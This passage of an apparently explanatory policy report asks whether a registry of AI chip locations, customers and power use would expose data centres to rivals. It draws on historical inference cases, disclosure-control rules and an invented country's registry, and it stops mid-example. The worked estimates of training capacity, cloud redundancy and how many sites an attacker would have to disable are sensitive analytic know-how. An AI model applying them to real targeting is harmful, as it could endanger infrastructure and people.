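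In pure aggregation, by contrast, only the number of records matters, and no particular record leads to the secret. The traditional example is an intelligence agency's phone book, in which each entry is unclassified but the book as a whole is classified. A caller who knows an employee's name may get that person's number from the operator, but isn't allowed to have the book. Ashby and colleagues credit the example to Teresa Lunt's 1989 paper "Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies".

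In the phone book example, it is hard to say what the agency wants to hide. Ashby and colleagues suggest several possibilities, including the agency's total staff, the size of each department, and the identity of people with special skills. They think officials mostly adopt such rules to prevent some inference. If so, a limit on the number of entries is a rough substitute for working out which facts would reveal the secret.

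Their example of an Army troop list shows how the substitute can fail badly. Information about each unit is unclassified, but the full list is classified. If the purpose is to hide the Army's fighting strength, a list of only the combat units would reveal it, no matter how many other units the Army left off. A list of the communications units might also reveal it.

A numerical limit on chip records would have the same weakness. A rule that counted any 1,000 location records as sensitive would treat 1,000 servers in separate offices the same as a cluster of 1,000.

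### Why the two need different remedies

When only the link between two facts is sensitive, the owner of the data can protect it by storing the facts separately. For example, a company may consider names and salaries harmless on their own but want to hide who earns what. It can move the salaries to a separate table with restricted access, and everyone can still use the staff list.

The same approach works for larger combinations. In an example that Ashby and colleagues take from the computer scientist T. Y. Lin, four combinations of facts are sensitive:

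- A, B, C
- A, C, F
- D, F, Y, Z
- E, F, G, H

Every combination includes A or F, so classifying those two facts protects all four combinations and leaves the other eight facts open. Classifying C and F would work equally well, so the owner can choose whichever pair people need less.

The serial number is the most obvious link to remove between records about chips. A registry could file locations under one set of numbers and customers under another, and have someone else hold the table that matches them. This would work only if nothing else connected the two files. If a single customer rents an entire building, the address identifies that customer just as effectively as a serial number would.

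In pure aggregation, any large enough set of entries is sensitive, so the database has to limit how many entries each person collects rather than hide a link between particular entries. Ashby and colleagues describe a database of 1,000 entries in which any set of more than 300 is sensitive. The administrator can divide the entries into ten blocks of 100 and let each user see three. But some users will need entries outside their three blocks, and four users who pool their blocks can cover all ten.

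*Aggregation in Relational Databases* (Motro, Marks and Jajodia, 1994) proposes that a database record which entries each user has seen and refuse further requests once the user reaches a threshold. This stops a user from exceeding the threshold by asking for a few entries a day, but it doesn't stop a group of users who each stay below it. The paper also notes that the database must protect equivalent information. If everyone in Division A works in Building 1, for example, limiting access to the division's staff list is useless unless the building's list is limited too.

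A cruder method is for an agency to classify every entry and release them one at a time on request, as the telephone operator does, but this becomes unworkable when requests are frequent. Another is to classify enough entries that the rest stay below the threshold, as the AEC did in 1959, though this hides some entries from people who need them. Ashby and colleagues conclude that designers could already solve the linking problem, but that effective ways to enforce a limit on the number of entries still needed research. They add that some researchers considered such limits unsound in principle.

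All these controls are meant mainly to stop insiders who have permission to see some of the data and want more. A limit on queries does not stop a thief who copies the whole registry. Splitting the data between organisations is a better defence against theft, but it protects only the links between the separated records. If one organisation holds all the locations, a thief who breaks into it can still count the chips and map the largest clusters, even without learning who the customers are.

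### How few points identify a phone

Linking records can require surprisingly little information. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and three colleagues published "Unique in the Crowd", a study of 15 months of mobile-phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. The researchers picked a few of these hour and antenna pairs at random from one person's records and checked whether anyone else's records contained the same pairs. Four pairs were enough to single out about 95% of the people, and two singled out more than half.

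Some arithmetic makes this less mysterious:

35 × 35 × 35 × 35 ≈ 1.5 million

If each new point leaves only one in 35 of the remaining candidates, four points leave one person. A point can easily narrow the candidates that much, since very few people in a country are near a given antenna in a given hour. The records contained no names, so an attacker would still need another source, such as a few dated social media posts, to learn that a particular person had been in those four places.

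Later studies found that the figure depends on the population. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) estimated that four points would single out 93% of people even in a population of 60 million. The proven lower bound was only 22%, but it rose to 87% with five points. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75% of the users analysed in Shenzhen, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. People who make few calls leave few points, and people with similar routines are harder to tell apart.

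These results don't carry over to servers. The method works because people move, so each new point adds information. A server usually stays in one building, so the first point narrows the search to that building and later points add nothing. If a hall contains 10,000 servers, their location histories may all be identical, so the 95% figure doesn't show that four pings would identify a chip.

However, a rival may not need to identify the chip, because it mainly wants to know about the building. A single record with an address is enough to find the building. Usage records resemble phone records more closely than location records do, because a cluster's power draw changes from hour to hour. A few readings might therefore distinguish one cluster from another, but the phone studies did not test this.

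### The Yale experiment of 1951

In the summer of 1951 the CIA hired a group at Yale University to find out how much it could learn about the US armed forces from public sources. CIA analysts were trying to predict what the Soviet Union would do, which depended partly on what Soviet leaders knew about American strength. Sherman Kent, then a senior CIA analyst, described the project more than 20 years later in *The Yale Report*. He wrote that the historian William Dunham recruited 15 people from his own and six other departments, including classics, English and biology, and that only a few had any intelligence experience.

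The group used only unclassified printed material, and CIA's *Historical Staff Source Index* also records that the study relied on publicly available information. In 99 person-weeks, the group produced 627 pages. It gave the locations of about 251 army units, from an infantry division in Darmstadt to an anti-aircraft battalion in the Panama Canal Zone. It also correctly identified Heavy Attack Wing 1 as the first naval unit able to deliver an atomic bomb, a fact the Navy had classified as secret.

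Kent told the CIA's director that the report was probably about 90% correct, a guess he made after going quickly over its conclusions with one of its authors. A few weeks later President Truman told reporters that newspapers and "slick magazines" had revealed 95% of the country's secret information. Kent thought Truman had misunderstood. Most of the material had come from official and semi-official releases by the defence establishment itself, and officials had at some point declassified nearly all of it, formally or informally. Neither percentage was a measurement, so the experiment is good evidence of how much amateurs could collect but weaker evidence of how accurate the report was.

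Kent does report a later check on one part, the size of the nuclear stockpile, which the group got wrong. A physicist who had not worked on the bomb estimated that the United States had between 600 and 2,400 atomic bombs, most likely about 1,500. More than two decades later, an official who knew the true number received permission to comment and said the estimate was too high.

The official added that the mistake was unnecessary, because the physicist had overlooked two public sources. One was a Canadian royal commission's report on a Soviet spy ring, which contained the power levels of the plutonium reactors at Hanford. The other was the AEC's own reports to Congress. A simplified version of the calculation for plutonium bombs shows why the power level mattered:

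number of bombs ≈ reactor power × days of operation × plutonium made per unit of power per day ÷ plutonium in each bomb

Doubling the estimate of any one of the first three quantities doubles the answer. The official said the group could have calculated the stockpile very precisely with the missing data and more expertise. Kent thought the Soviet Union had probably done so.

This is an example of the AEC's "quantity or rate", and it suggests how a leaked registry could matter even if it contained only one new fact. The first section's estimate of a training run's size is also a product of several quantities, one of which is the number of chips. A rival that already had good figures for the others could complete the estimate if the registry revealed that number.

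Kent also noticed that publishing nearly everything makes it easier to guess the rest. He compared it to giving someone the equation 2 + 1 + X = 5. The same kind of subtraction can sometimes recover one contributor's figure from published totals.

### The nuclear list of 2009

On 7 May 2009, the US Government Printing Office mistakenly posted a 266-page list of civilian nuclear sites and activities on its website. The list was a draft declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Energy Department, the Commerce Department and the NRC had each supplied information, which Commerce had combined into one document.

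The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, spent five months investigating the mistake. *Managing Sensitive Information* (GAO, 2009) traces it partly to the document's label. The agencies had marked their own contributions for official use only, but the combined document carried an IAEA marking that had no legal meaning in the United States. A covering message described it as "Sensitive but Unclassified", which the House parliamentarian took to mean that Congress could publish it. A clerk had doubts and locked the document in a safe while she consulted four offices, then sent it to the printer on their advice.

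The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that campaigns for less government secrecy, found the list on 1 June and posted it on its own site. The printing office removed its copy, but GAO still found others online in October.

Officials from all the agencies that had compiled the list told GAO that everything in it was unclassified and most of it already public, but that putting it in one document had made it sensitive. But some of the details were sensitive by themselves, so the case is an imperfect example of harmless facts becoming sensitive in combination. The list gave the building and vault numbers of a store of highly enriched uranium at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. It also gave some sites' actual annual production, while the public figures showed only how much they were licensed to produce.

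Officials at the Energy and State Departments also worried that other governments could look for gaps and errors in the list and press the IAEA to inspect American sites more thoroughly, which would take inspectors away from countries such as Iran and Syria. This problem arises only if the list claims to be complete, because a partial list is expected to leave things out.

Officials from Energy, Commerce and the NRC said that the release did not appear to have damaged national security. The Energy Department asked its laboratories to review their protection but did not increase protection anywhere. At the sites the NRC oversees, only the operators of the Turkey Point power station in Florida expressed concern, and they decided that their existing security was sufficient. Energy Secretary Steven Chu had been more worried when the news broke. He told a House hearing that the disclosure about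 Y-12 was "of great concern", according to AP's *Gov't posts sensitive list of US nuclear sites* (2009).

FAS thought it odd that GAO still called the list sensitive. Its post *GAO: Release of Nuclear Document Caused No Damage* (2009) pointed out that GAO wanted strict new procedures to prevent another release even though publication had had no adverse consequences. The criticism is fair, because officials never gave an example of somebody using the list to do harm.

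But FAS also made GAO's finding sound more certain than it was. GAO was reporting the opinion of agencies that had cleared the document before its release. None of them had formally assessed the damage, because they believed the rules required an assessment only after a release that could harm national security. GAO finished its work about six months after the list appeared, and a foreign military planner who had found the list useful would have been unlikely to reveal it. Nuclear plants stay in the same place for decades, so a copy downloaded in 2009 would have remained useful long after the audit ended.

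## What would compiled chip locations and usage records reveal?

The Commerce Department has not yet built its proposed record of exported chips, so an invented registry is the easiest way to show what a rival could learn from one. The example country has 200,000 AI chips, all H100s, which four companies operate at twelve sites. Its compute registry lists every chip's serial number, address, operator and main customer, along with each site's monthly power draw. The table groups the entries by site and gives each site's average power draw for May.

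| Site | Operator | Chips | Power in May (MW) | Main customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 100,000 | 93 | Quill, an AI developer |
| 2 | Alder | 12,000 | 8 | Quill |
| 3 | Alder | 6,000 | 4 | Small businesses |
| 4 | Birch | 24,000 | 16 | Public cloud |
| 5 | Birch | 20,000 | 13 | Public cloud |
| 6 | Birch | 16,000 | 10 | Public cloud |
| 7 | Birch | 4,000 | 1.5 | Defence ministry |
| 8 | Cedar | 8,000 | 2 | None yet |
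| 9 | Cedar | 5,000 | 3 | Banks |
| 10 | Cedar | 2,000 | 1 | Hospitals |
| 11 | Dogwood | 2,000 | 1.2 | Universities |
| 12 | Dogwood | 1,000 | 0.8 | Weather service |

The power figures are based on an assumed round figure of 1 kW per chip at full load, including the chip's share of server power and cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, uses the same ratio, about 10 MW for 10,000 chips. An idle chip is assumed to use a quarter as much, because *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI data centre's idle power at 20–25% of full load.

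### From one chip to one site

A single entry shows that one AI chip is at site 1. A rival who read it would know that the site had AI hardware, but not whether it held eight chips or 100,000.

All the entries for site 1 together give a count, which answers a question about capability: how large a model could somebody train there? Suppose a developer uses all 100,000 chips for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and they again achieve 40% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second:

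100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations

That is three times the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in the Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal. Site 1 would pass the threshold in 29 days, and Site 4, the next largest, in 121 days.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The registry counts installed chips, but the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The speed of a chip also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Nvidia's older A100 is twice as fast with 8-bit integers as with 16-bit numbers, according to figures quoted by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

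The 40% figure is another likely source of error. Mughees and colleagues write that chip utilisation in training often approaches 80%, but this probably measures how busy the chips are rather than how much of their top arithmetic speed they reach. An analyst who put 80% into the formula instead of 40% would double the answer.

If only 80,000 chips worked on the run and achieved 30% of their top speed, the total would be about 2 × 10^26. If all the site's chips achieved 40% in a format twice as fast, it would be about 6 × 10^26. Both figures are above 10^26, so a rival could be fairly confident that site 1 can train a model of that size in three months. It would be much less confident that anyone had done so, because the same chips might have spent the 90 days on fifty smaller experiments.

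### The Urals power grid

The CIA faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when it wanted to know how much uranium-235 and plutonium the Soviet Union was making for bombs. The Soviet authorities severely restricted travel in the Urals, where the main plants were. Lowenhaupt, who worked in the CIA's Nuclear Energy Division, explains in *The Decryption of a Picture* that a plant's output of these materials is directly proportional to the power it consumes. The division therefore tried to find out how much electricity each plant received.

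In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves showed him a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid, with a large diagram of the network on the wall. A censor had taped over the names and meters. Reeves had once controlled Boston's electricity from a similar room, so he knew roughly what such a diagram would contain, but he didn't know what the Soviet symbols meant.

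Reeves began with the Kama hydroelectric plant. It had 24 small generators, so its panel had to be unusually long. A Soviet trade journal had printed a diagram of the plant's transmission lines, and a long panel in the corner of the photograph had the same connections. He then followed each line to the next station. British visitors had reported five generators at one plant and eight at another, and the panels he matched to those plants had five and eight dots.

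It took him months to work out the rest. He later recalled using 103 references from Soviet newspapers and technical journals, four reports by visiting delegations, 11 from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Photographs from balloons that had drifted over the Urals showed him the gaps that power lines left in the forest.

In April 1959 Reeves estimated that the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk received 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the plant that July, and the pictures showed that his estimate was only about 10% too high. Lowenhaupt recalls in the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* that he had wanted such photographs for a decade, partly because they would reveal how much electricity and cooling water a plant consumed. Cloud covered Kyshtym, so the flight provided no check on Reeves's estimate of 150 MW for the plutonium reactor there.

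Reeves needed eight months and well over a hundred sources to find a number that the hypothetical registry lists in one row. The censor's tape did little to stop him, because the layout of the lines identified the stations. A registry that replaced site names with codes would have the same weakness, because the chip count would identify the only site in the country with 100,000 chips.

However, electricity use is a less reliable guide to computing than to uranium enrichment. The energy an operation takes varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, so a power reading gives only a rough estimate of the amount of computing, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham found.

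It is hard to count chips from a power reading. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which an H100 server, which normally holds eight chips, peaked at 8.4 kW although its maker rated it at 10.2 kW. Cooling and other overheads add perhaps 10–20%. Depending on which figures an analyst used, they could estimate that the 93 MW at site 1 powers anywhere from about 61,000 to 93,000 busy chips. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the size of a load doesn't show whether a site is used for AI, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills can also draw 10 MW around the clock. A registry with chip counts would show a rival both that a site is used for AI and how many chips it has.

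### One operator and the whole country

The entries for a single operator mainly show how vulnerable it is. Alder has 118,000 chips, but 85% of them are in one building, so a fire or an attack at site 1 would cripple the company. Birch's 64,000 chips are at four sites, and the largest holds little more than a third of them.

Suppose Birch runs sites 4, 5 and 6 as one cloud region, in which each site can take over work from the others. Amazon organises its cloud in a similar way, with at least three separate zones in each region, according to Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*. If power rises steadily with the number of busy chips, a rival can estimate how much of the region Birch is using:

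busy chips = all chips × (power − idle power) ÷ (full power − idle power)

For site 4, this is 24,000 × (16 − 6) ÷ (24 − 6), or about 13,300 chips. The three sites together have 60,000 chips, of which about 32,000 are busy. If the rival disabled any one site, the other two could still do all the work. If it disabled two, at most 24,000 chips would remain. The rival would therefore know that it had to hit two sites to interrupt the service, although no entry in the registry says so. (Demand on a busy evening is higher than the monthly average, so one site might sometimes be enough.)

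On 11 October 2018, WikiLeaks published an internal Amazon document from late 2015 with the addresses and some operational details of more than 100 data centres in nine countries, according to the WikiLeaks announcement reproduced by UCI Libraries. Axios' *WikiLeaks outs Amazon's alleged data center locations* (2018) reported that 38 were in Virginia. Amazon had mostly kept the locations secret or obscured them by using other company names, according to the trade publication DCD. The document linked the buildings to Amazon.

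The details beside the addresses were sensitive too. TechSpot's *Wikileaks dumps Amazon data center locations for all to see* reports that the document gave contact names and phone numbers for many sites and marked some as completely unmanned. A burglar or saboteur could use the contact details to impersonate a supplier, and might target a site with no staff. But these reports were published at the same time as the document, so they can't show whether anyone later used it to do harm.

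A complete national list also shows which sites have no substitute. In the invented registry, one building holds half of the country's computing power, and no other single site could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. Birch could perhaps link its three cloud sites and reach 10^26 in 48 days, but it would have to build a very fast network between them and turn away its customers.

The complete list also shows more precisely what the country could do without site 1. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, and sites 4, 5 and 6 each have at least that many. A rival who destroyed site 1 would stop the largest training runs, but the country could still train a model of Llama 3 405B's size at any of those three sites.

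### Usage over time

One month of power readings shows how busy each site is, and several months show what has changed. The next table covers four of the sites from February to July.

| Site | Idle (MW) | Full load (MW) | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 28 | 93 | 93 | 93 | 55 | 58 |
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 15 | 15 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
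| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Site 1 was almost idle in February and then about 91% busy for three months, most likely because Quill began a large training run around the start of March. A rival could infer that the run finished in May and that Quill may well release a new model in the following months.

In June the site fell to about 40% busy and stayed near that level. Quill may have moved from training the model to serving it to users, but smaller experiments could produce the same monthly average. Site 8 has drawn only its idle 2 MW for six months, so its 8,000 chips are spare capacity that the government could use in an emergency.

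Hourly power readings would make it easier to distinguish training from serving users. Mughees and colleagues explain that a training run's power draw looks almost flat at hourly resolution. The load from serving users rises and falls with the time of day and the day of the week. If site 1 drew far more power on weekday afternoons than at four in the morning, a rival would have good reason to think people were using the model.

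More frequent power readings can reveal training more directly. About once a second, the chips in a training run stop calculating and exchange their results, and the site's power briefly drops. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for this cycle with a method astronomers use to follow faint signals whose frequency drifts. In five-minute recordings with at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without training. At one reading a second it detected only a third of the runs, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

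These results come from simulated power traces, which the researchers could not check against measurements from a real data centre. They also warn that other work with a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents, could set off the detector. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the cycle, and a data centre might install them anyway to protect the grid.

Other researchers have tested real chips. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine standard measurements once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their software could tell with 98.2% accuracy whether a chip was training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip.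 They could distinguish with 97% accuracy between training, running a finished model and non-AI work, using five-second recordings. Training was easiest to recognise when the chip was updating the model's parameters.

| Record | Readings | What a rival could learn | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site power, monthly | 1 a month | How busy the site is, and roughly when a large job began or ended | The arithmetic above |
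| Site power, hourly | 1 an hour | Whether the load is steady or follows users' habits | Mughees and colleagues |
| Site power, fast meter | At least 2 a second | Whether a large training run is under way | Kimpson and colleagues, in simulation |
| A chip's own measurements | 1 a second | Whether the chip is training a model | Rahman and Tajdari, on nine chip models |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | 10 million a second | Whether the chip is training, running a model or doing other work | Gargiulo and Kulp, on one chip |

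The researchers want to help inspectors enforce limits on training, but a spy could use the same methods. Inspectors have to catch operators who disguise their training, and accuracy in Rahman and Tajdari's hardest tests of this kind fell to between 43% and 87%. A spy who stole the logs a company keeps for itself would have an easier task in this respect, because the company has no reason to disguise them and the spy could usually trust them.

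The time between readings matters because a one-second cycle disappears in an hourly or monthly average and can't be recovered from a registry that holds only averages. The chip measurements in Rahman and Tajdari's study are more worrying, because all recent Nvidia GPUs provide them and many operators already collect similar data. They also argue that registries and location checks are insufficient unless a regulator understands what the chips are doing. Governments that agree may ask for the records that would be most useful to a spy.

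None of these methods reveals what a model is for, how good it is or whether the training succeeded. Power readings from a weather model and a weapons-design model of the same size might look much the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and use may also become harder to tell apart as the two grow more alike. For example, developers now often train a model by having it write many answers and rewarding the good ones. While the model writes, the chips do the same work as when they serve users.

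### Customer names and the Gulf attacks

Customer names can change which site a rival cares about. Site 7 has only 2% of the country's chips, but its customer is the defence ministry. Between May and June, its utilisation rose from about 17% to 93%. A rival that didn't know the customer would see only a small cloud site getting busier, but one that did might suspect that the ministry was preparing an operation, though the ministry may only have installed new logistics software.

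The names also show who depends on whom. Quill uses 112,000 chips, more than half the country's total, and rents all of them from Alder. A rival who wanted to slow Quill down could attack, hack or try to buy Alder.

Iran's attacks on data centres in the Gulf suggest how useful such names could be in a war. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon confirmed both strikes and said that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site in Bahrain, according to Chan. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, describes the attack as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centres in a conflict. It disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that AWS said in September it could not restore data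 held only in one of its three UAE zones, and that its Bahrain region was effectively offline.

RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* judges it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites on purpose, but highly unlikely that it knew whether American or Israeli forces were using them. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their clients or say where they host each client's work. According to Kahn, Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had attacked the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. That claim may be propaganda, but if it is true, Iran used drones to look for information that a customer list would have supplied.

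A customer list might protect some sites. RUSI explains that the laws of war protect a data centre that does only civilian work, but that armies can't reliably identify such centres. An attacker who had the invented registry would have no excuse for mistaking the hospitals' site for a military one. But the registry would also help the attacker find site 7 and argue that striking it was lawful.

Iran didn't need a registry to find large data centres. Amazon's leaked list could not have helped, because none of the nine countries on it was in the Gulf. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that the data centres of AWS and its competitors are massive and hard to hide. An attacker doesn't need a detailed plan of the interior either. Kahn reports that Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said that knocking out some of the chillers can take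 a data centre fully offline.

After the strikes, Iran publicly showed how much it knew about technology sites. In March the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of about 30 that it called "enemy technology infrastructure". Desmarais (2026) reports in *‘Enemy technology infrastructure’* that the list included offices as well as data centres, and gave their role in AI or cloud computing as the main reason for choosing them. On 3 April a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE, OpenAI's AI campus in Abu Dhabi, if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that his video showed satellite imagery of the campus with the message "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google."

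A list of addresses would therefore have added little to Iran's knowledge of the biggest and best-known sites. It would be more useful for finding small sites like the defence ministry's, which hold a few thousand chips and look like ordinary offices or warehouses.

### Would chip tracking create a map of targets?

Some critics of the Chip Security Act fear that tracking would expose sites to attack. In May 2025 Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, warned in Tech Policy Press that it could do more to "broadcast sensitive locations" than to protect them. He thought location beacons, GPS components and features that make a chip "call home" would give hackers a way in.

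China soon raised a similar concern about a chip already on sale. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims from US experts that the chips could be used to track users' locations or disabled remotely. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips contained backdoors.

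Hoefer worried about outsiders breaking into a tracking system, but China's rival, the US government, could compile a record of American chips in China without breaking in. Other countries that import the chips might also object to the US government knowing how much computing power they have.

Supporters of tracking reply that their preferred method reveals much less than critics suggest. Ping-based verification doesn't give a chip's exact location or expose the data it processes, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. It doesn't need a backdoor or a "kill switch" for disabling chips, and the bill requires neither. Transformer adds that Nvidia treats fears of backdoors and of tracking as the same problem, because both could cost it the trust of foreign customers. CSIS draws a comparison with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption device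 whose keys the government would have held. Foreign companies responded by advertising alternatives that the US government couldn't unlock.

The supporters are right that a ping is too imprecise to map targets, and the chip doesn't broadcast its position publicly. But their reply doesn't apply to a registry that stores the ping with an address, a customer's name and a record of use.

Hoefer's alternative has the same weakness. He wants Congress to monitor who acquires high-end chips and how they use them, rather than where the chips are. That might catch more smugglers, but it would also produce the kind of customer and usage records that revealed the most about Quill and the defence ministry.

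## Do published totals hide individual sites?

A government that wanted to publish data from the invented registry without exposing site 1 would probably publish only totals. Statistical offices do this with tax returns and farm surveys, and it works when many contributors each supply a small part of the total. If 5,000 farms in a county grow wheat, the county's total harvest reveals almost nothing about any one farm. Totals protect contributors much less when a few of them supply most of the amount, and a handful of companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

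The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The figures are approximate because Epoch's data omits some owners and Epoch converts different chips into H100 equivalents by their top speed alone. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25% of the computing power sold since 2022.

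A single worldwide total would still hide Google's holdings fairly well, since no other owner could learn much about them by subtracting its own chips. The risk of exposure grows as each total covers less, such as one region or one type of chip. About three quarters of Google's computing power comes from TPUs, which it designs itself, while the other four companies rely mostly on Nvidia chips. A table that split the world's chips by designer could therefore nearly reveal Google's holdings. If Google owned nearly all the TPUs, a reader could estimate its total computing power by dividing the TPU figure by 0.75.

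### Three tests for a total

Statisticians have standard tests for whether a total reveals too much. *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data*, Linehan and Dineen's guidance for Ireland's Central Statistics Office, covers a minimum frequency rule, a dominance rule and a p% rule. An office that finds a total unsafe usually suppresses it by leaving that cell of the table blank.

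The minimum frequency rule requires a published total to cover at least a set number of contributors, often three. With only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's exactly. The US Census of Agriculture, for instance, has withheld totals that cover fewer than three farms. But the rule doesn't account for contributors' size, so a region with 50 chip owners would pass even if one of them had 99% of the chips.

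The dominance rule classifies a total as unsafe if its n largest contributors account for more than k% of it, for example if the top two account for more than 85%.

The p% rule asks how closely a competitor could estimate the largest contributor. If X is the total, x1 the largest contribution and x2 the second largest, the total is unsafe when

X − x1 − x2 < p% of x1

Suppose a region has 500,000 AI chips, of which firm A has 400,000, firm B has 80,000 and several small firms have the remaining 20,000. If the total were published, firm B could subtract its own chips and estimate that A has 420,000. That is only 5% too high, so a 10% rule forbids publication. The small firms would need at least 40,000 chips between them for the rule to allow publication.

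The rule focuses on B because the second-largest contributor can subtract more from the total than anyone else trying to estimate A. A foreign intelligence service that stole B's inventory could do the same subtraction. If it could also estimate the small firms' combined 20,000 chips to within 50%, it would place A between 390,000 and 410,000, an error of at most 2.5%. A stricter version, the (p, q) rule, accounts for such prior knowledge by assuming that everyone can already estimate the other contributors' chip counts to within q%.

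That assumption is realistic for AI chips. Nvidia has said several times that its top four or five customers made up about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among named companies, then checks the result against what each company reports spending on equipment.

Merola (2018), in *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data*, shows that all of these rules except the simple count can be written as limits on the error of an estimate. The dominance rule sets its limit less directly, as two regions with 100,000 chips each illustrate:

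| Region | Firm A | Firm B | Others | Share of top two | B's estimate of A | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 60,000 | 20% |
| West | 89,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 99,000 | 11% |

A dominance rule based on the top two contributors treats the two regions the same, even though B can estimate A almost twice as precisely in the West. A 15% rule would forbid publishing the West's total but allow the other region's.

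Statistical offices often keep their value of p secret, because a published total is evidence that it passed the rule. If firm B saw a total of 500,000, it could work out that A had at most 420,000 chips. If B also knew that the office used a 10% rule, it could lower that limit to about 382,000.

In the invented country, Alder has 118,000 chips, Birch has 64,000 and the other two operators have 18,000 together. If Birch subtracted its own chips from the national total, it would overestimate Alder's by about 15%, so the total passes a rule that requires an error of at least 10%. Suppose that sites 1, 9 and 11 are in the same county, which publishes a total of 107,000. Cedar, which owns the 5,000 chips at site 9, would estimate site 1 at 102,000. That is only 2% too high, so the county total fails the rule. Someone who knew nothing about the smaller sites could assume that all the chips were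 at site 1 and still be only 7% too high.

Statisticians designed these tests to protect contributors from each other, which is only part of the problem here. The Census of Agriculture's parent agency has published some unsafe estimates when every party at risk agreed. Alder could give similar consent for site 1, but an attack on the site would harm the whole country. The tests also don't check whether the total itself is sensitive, so they wouldn't help a government hide that it had only 200,000 chips.

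### Subtracting one total from another

Two totals that each pass every test can still reveal an individual site when compared. For example, a county might publish a total of 60,000 chips in March and 92,000 in April, both from a dozen operators of similar size. If local newspapers reported that one new data centre opened in April and nobody else expanded, a reader could subtract the totals and learn that the new data centre has 32,000 chips. Subtraction would also reveal the government's total if one agency published a figure for all data centres in a region and another published a figure that left out the government's.

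A single table can also reveal a figure that its publisher has suppressed, because its rows and columns add up to totals. The next table shows the number of chips, in thousands, by region and main use in another invented country. The country's statisticians want to hide the figure for government chips in the Centre, which is 4,000.

| Region | AI developers | Cloud | Government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
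| North | 112 | 24* | 7* | 143 |
| Centre | 30 | 20* | 4* | 54 |
| South | 18 | 16 | 9 | 43 |
| Total | 160 | 60 | 20 | 240 |

If they blank out only the 4, a reader can recover it from the row (54 − 30 − 20 = 4). If they also blank out the 20 beside it, the reader can use the column instead (20 − 7 − 9 = 4). So they must also blank out the 7, and then the 24, because otherwise the reader could recover the 7 from the North's row.

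The office therefore has to blank out four numbers, marked with asterisks, to hide one. Statisticians call the extra blanks secondary suppression. The reader can still work out that the government has between 0 and 11,000 chips in the Centre, because the two missing government figures must add up to 11,000. If that range is too narrow, the office has to blank out more cells or merge regions. Choosing which cells to blank out in a large set of linked tables is too complicated to do by hand, so offices use software to look for a pattern that loses as little information as possible.

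### Rebuilding the records

Subtraction is the simplest case of a more general attack, in which a reader treats every published total as an equation and solves them all at once. Suppose an agency publishes three totals, each covering two of the same three data centres, P, Q and R:

- P and Q, in the same county: 30,000 chips
- Q and R, on the same power company's grid: 26,000 chips
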